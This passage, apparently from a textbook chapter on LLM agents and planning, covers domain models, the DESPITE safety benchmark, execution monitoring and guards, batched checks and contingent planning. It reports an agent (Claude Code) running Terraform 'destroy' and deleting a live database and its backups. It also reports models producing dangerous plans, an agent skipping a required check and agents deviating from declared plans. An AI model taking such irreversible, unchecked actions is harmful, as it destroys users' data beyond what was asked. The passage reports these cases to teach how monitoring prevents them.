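| GPT-5 mini | plain | 72.4 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | CGAP | 86.3 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

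CGAP did better in every comparison, though with gpt-oss-20b it used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens. When the language model wrote the plan itself, instead of the plan being found by search, the score fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points with gpt-oss-20b and by at most 4.8 with GPT-5 mini. The search may matter even less for frontier models.

The search helped most where one call affects whether another will work. On the simulated phone, sending a message requires cellular service, which can't be switched on without first dealing with low-battery mode. In these scenarios, the plain agent with gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8. It scored 79.6 when the researchers added these rules to its prompt, and CGAP scored 98.4. A little under half of the gain therefore came from giving the agent the rules, which the researchers had written by hand, and the rest came from using a system that enforces them.

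### Learning the rules from experience

Some environments come with no descriptions. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the player sees a grid of coloured cells but is not told the rules, the goal or what the controls do. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes an agent that can write its own domain model as a Python program. The program must include four functions, which set up the starting state, compute the effect of an action, draw the resulting grid, and report whether the level is complete, lost or still in progress.

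Tycho tests the program by replaying past interactions. It starts from the first grid of a level, applies the recorded actions in order, and compares each predicted grid with the one the game showed. It can then search the program for a sequence of actions that completes the level, just as a planner searches a hand-written domain. That sequence is valid under the program, but even a program that passed the replay test may be wrong about a move the agent has never tried.

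In one game, the program contained a false rule that every piston extends downwards. A search of all 6,888 states reachable under that rule found no solution. The agent then considered that a piston might extend away from the surface that holds it, planned again, and finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

The program can also predict every movement correctly but have the wrong goal. In another game, it reproduced the observed moves exactly, but the agent had no example of success because it had never completed a level. The agent guessed several goals from pictures on the screen and made long plans to reach them, but after 314 actions it still had not completed a level.

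More accurate programs didn't always lead to better play. The researchers tested four ways of using the program with Claude Opus 4.8, each in one run of 25 games. Scores compare the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, with a maximum of 100. When the system automatically repaired the program after each mismatch, the program correctly predicted 88% of the moves tested, and the agent scored 83.07. When the agent decided when to request repairs, the program's accuracy was 16%, and the agent scored 88.49. An agent without a program scored 79.07. Because each method was run only once, the order of the two that used a program could be due to chance.

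By November 2026, newer models had little room left to improve on this test. Lehmann and colleagues ran four of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and they completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. The average score was at least 98.68 even without a program. Using a program still reduced the number of actions, by about 5% for the two GPT-6.2 models when a separate builder maintained it and by 12% to 14% for Claude Fable 5.2 with automatic repair. But it also made inference more expensive. For GPT-6.2 Sol, a full set of games cost $26 without a program and $164 with automatic repair. The extra cost may be worth paying when actions are slow, expensive or irreversible, as they often are for a robot.

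### Plans that work and cause harm

A plan can consist entirely of executable steps and reach its goal, yet still hurt someone. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example of a robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

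Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 such tasks in PDDL, based on household planning problems, a database of social norms and records of injuries. The language model sees the actions, the goal and facts such as "a child is near the table". A hidden version of the task adds a danger counter, d, which starts at zero. Each dangerous action a has a condition and an increment δ, and

d becomes d + δ when the agent takes action a in a state where the condition holds.

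A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with d still at zero. The model has to infer the dangers from the situation, and a program rather than a language model checks whether the plan is safe.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models, the newest from late 2025, on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of them but produced a dangerous one for more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting planned about as well, and 81.4% of its valid plans were safe. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 produced valid plans for 99.3% of the tasks, but only 56.7% of those plans were safe.

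The researchers also measured how often a model avoids danger whether or not its plan works, to separate planning ability from caution. Their program forces each action's preconditions to be true, runs the plan, and checks the danger counter. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of valid plans by 26.8 percentage points but the share that avoided danger by only 4.5. Across all 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely was close to the product of the two rates. A model that scores 50% on both would complete about 25% of tasks safely, and perfect planning would raise that only to 50%.

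VAL would accept all of the dangerous but valid plans if it checked them against the PDDL that the language model saw, because the plans are sound for a domain model that leaves out the danger. An ordinary planner can avoid the danger conditions once they are in the domain model, and the researchers used planners this way to produce a safe reference plan for every task. A developer should therefore write every foreseeable danger into the domain model or the goal.

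Avoiding dangers that nobody has listed still depends on the language model's judgement. Breaches of privacy and social norms were the hardest for the models to recognise. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. A robot with a long list of skills may therefore plan less safely than the main results suggest.

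## Monitoring and repairing the plan during execution

A plan can be valid, use only actions the agent can perform, and still fail during execution, because VAL checks the plan only against the domain model. For example, a package may slip during loading, or it may have been in Lyon all along. Another driver may take the truck, or a road in the problem file may not exist.

Execution monitoring means comparing the world with the plan while the agent acts. It lets the agent stop or change course before one failure ruins the steps that follow, though it can't make a failed action succeed.

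### From a valid plan to a successful execution

For a valid plan to reach the goal in the world as well as in the domain model, five more things have to be true:

- The recorded initial state matches the real one.
- The preconditions in the domain model are enough for each action to work.
- Each action has the effects listed in the domain model, and no others that matter to the plan.
- Nobody else changes a fact that the plan depends on.
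- The agent carries out the planned actions in the planned order.

If all five hold, the record is right at the start, and every action changes the record and the world in the same way. The two therefore still agree at the end, so the world satisfies the goal because the record does. If any of the five is false, the guarantee covers the plan but not its execution.

It is safe to assume that the plan will be followed when an ordinary program executes a planner's output, but less so when a language model does. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses the term "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" for cases in which an agent announces a plan and then departs from it. A verifier's approval of the announced plan does not cover the actions the agent takes instead.

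### Checks before and after each step

A monitor usually works as follows:

1. Before each action, observe the facts in its preconditions and confirm that they hold.
2. If the action is irreversible, also confirm that it will affect only the intended objects, and obtain any approval it needs.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Observe the result and compare it with the predicted effects.
5. If they match, continue. If not, correct the recorded state, then retry, replan or stop.

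The right response to a mismatch depends on its cause. In *Soteria* (2026), a language model executes a formally verified plan, and a guard blocks any call that the plan doesn't allow. In one example, the model tried to skip a required check while cancelling a booking. The guard blocked the call and listed the available actions, and the model corrected itself. If a tool returns an error, the model may try again. But if a tool runs and its result contradicts the effect in its description, Soteria halts, because the description used in the proof is wrong and a retry would rely on it too.

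Many environments, such as websites, have no domain model to predict the effects of actions. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses a language model to judge, after each subgoal, whether a web agent has achieved it. The agent then moves on, retries or replans. This is easy to set up, but a wrong judgment can make the agent move on too early or repeat a finished step.

Checking an action after it runs is of limited use if the action can't be undone. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called TaskVM that distinguishes reversible effects, irreversible effects, and effects that a later action can compensate for. A truck can drive back from London, and a traveller can cancel a hotel room, perhaps for a fee, but someone who pays a stranger may not be able to recover the money. More of the checking therefore has to happen before actions that are hard to undo.

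### When loading fails silently

Suppose the truck's loading equipment reports success, but the package is still on the ground. Without observations, the agent's record no longer matches the world. As before, the truck's position comes first.

| Action | Recorded state | Real state |
|---|---|---|
| start | (Paris, Paris) | (Paris, Paris) |
| load | (Paris, aboard) | (Paris, Paris) |
| drive to London | (London, aboard) | (London, Paris) |
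| unload | (London, London) | (London, Paris) |

The agent reports a delivery that never happened. Checking preconditions against the record would not help, because the record already contains the predicted effects.

If the agent looks for the package after loading, it sees the mismatch while still in Paris and loads again, which takes one extra action. If it checks only the preconditions of the next action, the truck leaves empty, because driving requires only a truck in Paris and a road. The agent then discovers the failure in London, where the shortest repair takes four actions: drive back, load, drive to London, and unload.

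A more thorough monitor checks everything that the rest of the plan needs. A program can compute these facts in advance by working backward from the goal. If G is the set of goal facts, Pᵢ the preconditions of action i, and Eᵢ the facts that it makes true, then

Rₙ = G and Rᵢ₋₁ = (Rᵢ \ Eᵢ) ∪ Pᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the set of facts that must hold after action i. For the truck, this gives:

| Moment | Facts that must hold |
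|---|---|
| before loading | truck in Paris, package in Paris, road open |
| before driving | truck in Paris, package aboard, road open |
| before unloading | truck in London, package aboard |
| at the end | package in London |

In a valid plan like this one, the remaining steps will work in the domain model if and only if the listed facts hold. The monitor detects a closed road before loading starts and ignores changes that don't affect the remaining steps, such as the arrival of a second truck.

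Retrying makes sense if loading a package fails at random. With a failure rate of one in five, the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average. But if the package is too heavy, every attempt will fail, and a planner whose domain model omits weight will keep proposing the same action. After a limited number of retries, the system can hand the problem to a person or correct the domain model.

Under stronger assumptions, replanning does guarantee success. Suppose there are N states, the agent always observes the current one correctly, and the goal stays reachable whatever happens. Suppose also that each action has its predicted outcome with probability at least p > 0, however often it has failed before. From any state, a complete planner can find a plan of at most N − 1 steps, which works with probability at least pᴺ⁻¹. An agent that replans after every failure will therefore reach the goal eventually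 with probability 1. The overweight package violates the assumption about p, and a dropped vase would violate the assumption that the goal stays reachable.

### Fixed plans, ReAct and checked batches

ReAct, a method from 2022, avoids long plans. The language model writes a short thought, chooses one action, reads the result and repeats. It can therefore respond to unexpected results, but it needs a new model call for each action. An agent with a fixed plan needs only one call, but follows the plan whatever the results are.

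Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, tested a compromise in which the model writes up to five actions at once, with a short description of the expected result of each. After every action, a program compares the expectation with the observation. For text, it measures how similar they are in meaning, and for images it uses a vision-language model. If they don't match, the program discards the rest of the batch and calls the model again. An action that only gathers information has no expected result, so the program drops any state-changing actions that follow it in the batch, which the model wrote without that information.

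The table gives average scores out of 100, with token use as a share of ReAct's, weighted by price.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Unchecked batches | Checked batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.8 | 83.6 (57%) | 88.6 (65%) |
| ScienceWorld (experiments in text) | 89.4 | 82.6 (41%) | 88.9 (69%) |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks in images) | 66.9 | 56.6 (38%) | 67.8 (71%) |

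Checked batches did about as well as ReAct for roughly two thirds of the cost. In one run without checks, the agent tried to put a glass cup into a closed oven, received an error, and then switched the oven on. When the agent replanned only after the environment reported a failure, it scored 3.7 points lower than with full checks in an ALFWorld comparison and 5.2 points lower in a ScienceWorld one.

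The checks interrupted the agent often, especially when it worked from images. Only 29% of observations matched the expectation with images, compared with 67% with text. Zhu and colleagues point out that a matching observation doesn't show that the strategy is right.

Acting step by step helps only if the agent looks at the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave models the same tasks in two forms, an offline form in which the model wrote a whole plan and an online form in which it acted one step at a time. In the online form, the model could ask to see the state, but an action returned only an acknowledgement, and an inapplicable action ended the attempt. With a sufficient budget, the online form is never harder, because the agent can still write a full plan first and then carry it out.

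Yet online agents solved at most 40% of the solvable tasks, compared with up to 78% offline. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with a violated precondition. Adding a critic or a memory of past mistakes did not improve on ReAct. Newer models with built-in reasoning may inspect the state more often. But the result shows that agents in a loop don't always inspect the state when they can, whereas a monitor makes inspection compulsory.

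### The VReAct pilot

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) propose making such checks binding. A separate program can reject a step or an answer, and after a fixed number of rejections the agent has to stop and report where it failed. Their checks are mostly simple code, for example to test whether an answer is empty or of the wrong type. In a small pilot, they compared five agents, all using the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on five questions that each required linking four facts from a set of paragraphs.

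| Agent | Runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Checks, a planner and language-model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The agents without checks never finished. They kept calling tools until they reached a step limit or the model provider refused further requests. But the agents with checks also had extra loop controls, including one that intercepts repeated actions. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone may have kept those agents from doing the same, so the pilot can't show how much the checks contributed. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of runs, because most agents attempted the same five questions twice with no randomness. Eight correct runs out of ten therefore amount to about four questions out of five.

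Afoud and Wu report that planning's advantage disappeared once they added verification checks. The drop from eight correct runs to one is large, but the earlier advantage comes from exploratory runs with bigger models. In the pilot itself, both agents without checks scored zero, so planning showed no advantage. The finding is a reason to test planning and checks together on larger models, but it doesn't show that checks make planning unnecessary.

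The planner also divided its twelve steps among four subtasks, which left three for each, barely enough to search, read and answer. The judges rejected every plan they saw, on the grounds that it couldn't guarantee what a later search would find. The runs with rejected plans went ahead without one and produced all four correct answers in the last row.

In one traced run, a wrong answer passed the checks on its own step and led to an error in the next. The task was to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the coast of a certain continent. The second subtask returned the wrong man. The third was to find who had explored the coast of "the region" found by the second, and the agent answered James Cook. Each answer was non-empty, of the expected type, and present in the paragraphs. A precondition check on the third subtask would have caught the error, because that subtask needed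 a region and the second had returned a person.

### A deleted database

In February 2026, an unchecked step of this kind led an agent to delete a working database. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes what happened:

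1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list of existing resources, Terraform began to create duplicates.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
4. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the current one. It listed the live systems of a course platform.
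5. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, on the reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. The command deleted the live systems, including a database with two and a half years of coursework.

The reasoning in the last step would have been sound if the state file had still listed only the duplicates. After step 4 it no longer did, and neither Grigorev nor the agent checked. Terraform can list what a command would delete before deleting anything. Comparing that list with the duplicates the agent had already identified would have shown that the live database was on it, and the agent could have stopped.

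Grigorev had relied on automatic backups, but the same command deleted them too. The assumption that a step can be reversed also needs checking. Amazon's cloud service found a hidden copy and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev now reviews Terraform's plans and runs its commands himself, keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and tests every day that they can be restored.

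The account is Grigorev's own, and he blames himself more than the agent, which had advised him to keep the two projects separate. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that Claude Code can be set to ask for permission before taking specified actions. Many programmers let it act without asking to save time.

### Planning for several outcomes

A planner can also prepare for failures before they happen. In a non-deterministic planning problem, an action leads to one of a set of possible states, F(a, s), instead of a single state. For loading,

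F(load, (Paris, Paris)) = {(Paris, aboard), (Paris, Paris)}.

The solution is a policy that gives an action for every state that may arise: load in (Paris, Paris), drive in (Paris, aboard), and unload in (London, aboard). A strong policy reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps whatever happens. No strong policy exists here, because loading could fail any number of times. The policy above is strong cyclic, meaning the goal stays reachable from every state it can lead to. It succeeds unless loading fails forever. A sound planner returns only policies of the required kind, strong or strong cyclic, and a complete planner finds one whenever one exists.

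Preparing in advance matters most when a failure can't be repaired. Suppose loading by hand fails 20% of the time without harm, while a crane works 95% of the time and otherwise destroys the package. A planner that considers only the intended outcome may choose the crane, and replanning can't restore a destroyed package. If the probabilities are known, a planner can look for the policy most likely to succeed. Loading by hand can be retried after each failure, so its chance of eventual success, V, satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2V. This gives V = 1, compared with 0.95 for the crane.

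If part of the state is hidden, the planner can produce a contingent plan, which includes observations and branches. For example, if the package is either still in Paris or already at its destination in London, the agent can look in Paris first. If the package is there, the agent loads it, drives to London and unloads it. Otherwise, the agent can stop. To find such a plan, the planner has to track which states are still possible. The truck problem has six states but 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty sets of states, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states.

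### When a tool's reply is unknown in advance

Contingent planning requires a list of possible observations. "Is the package in Paris?" has two answers, but a flight search can return an enormous variety of results, and no planner could prepare a branch for each. Katz and colleagues suggest that code may suit such tasks better than a PDDL plan, because it can alternate between observing and acting and can loop over whatever a call returns. The earlier task of paying all of a user's friends might become:

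```
repeat:
    fetch the next page of friends and add it to the list
until no pages remain
for each friend in the list:
    if the service has no record of this payment:
        send the payment
        confirm that the service has recorded it
```

The first check in the loop helps avoid paying someone twice if a call went through but its reply got lost. The check works only if the service's records are up to date.

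Neither check shows that the agent has paid everyone. If the user has 50 friends and the service returns 20 per page, an agent that reads only one page will pay 20 of them, and every payment will pass its check. The code also needs to compare the length of the list with the total number of friends, if the service provides that total. Any proof about this policy has to assume that the list is complete and doesn't change during the run.

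### A planner in charge of several agents

Some systems have a classical planner decide which agent to call and leave the details to that agent. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, demonstrate this with travel booking. The PDDL plan says which flights, taxis and hotels to book. For each booking, a language-model agent looks up what is available and may choose a different item to stay within a budget that the PDDL doesn't mention. After each booking, a monitor checks for three kinds of failure:

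| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent booked nothing | Try again |
| The agent booked a different item from the one in the plan | Keep the booking, update the PDDL state and replan the rest |
| The bookings clash in time | Remove the latest booking, keep the others and replan |

Non-deterministic planning only partly fits this arrangement. It treats every outcome as chance and requires a policy that works for all of them. This is appropriate for an agent's mistakes, but an agent choosing among flights can pick one that suits the later steps. A planner that treats this choice as chance may report that no reliable policy exists, even though the agent could always choose a workable flight.

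Monitoring also requires an accurate record of what the agents did. In this system, another language model updates the PDDL state after a booking, and an error in that update would leave the planner starting from a false state, just as the silent loading failure did. Daneshi and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistencies between the results of different actions, and choosing plans that can still succeed if the monitor misses a failure. Their demonstration cannot yet recover when none of the available options fits the budget. They propose undoing earlier bookings one at a time, which would work only for bookings the traveller can still cancel.
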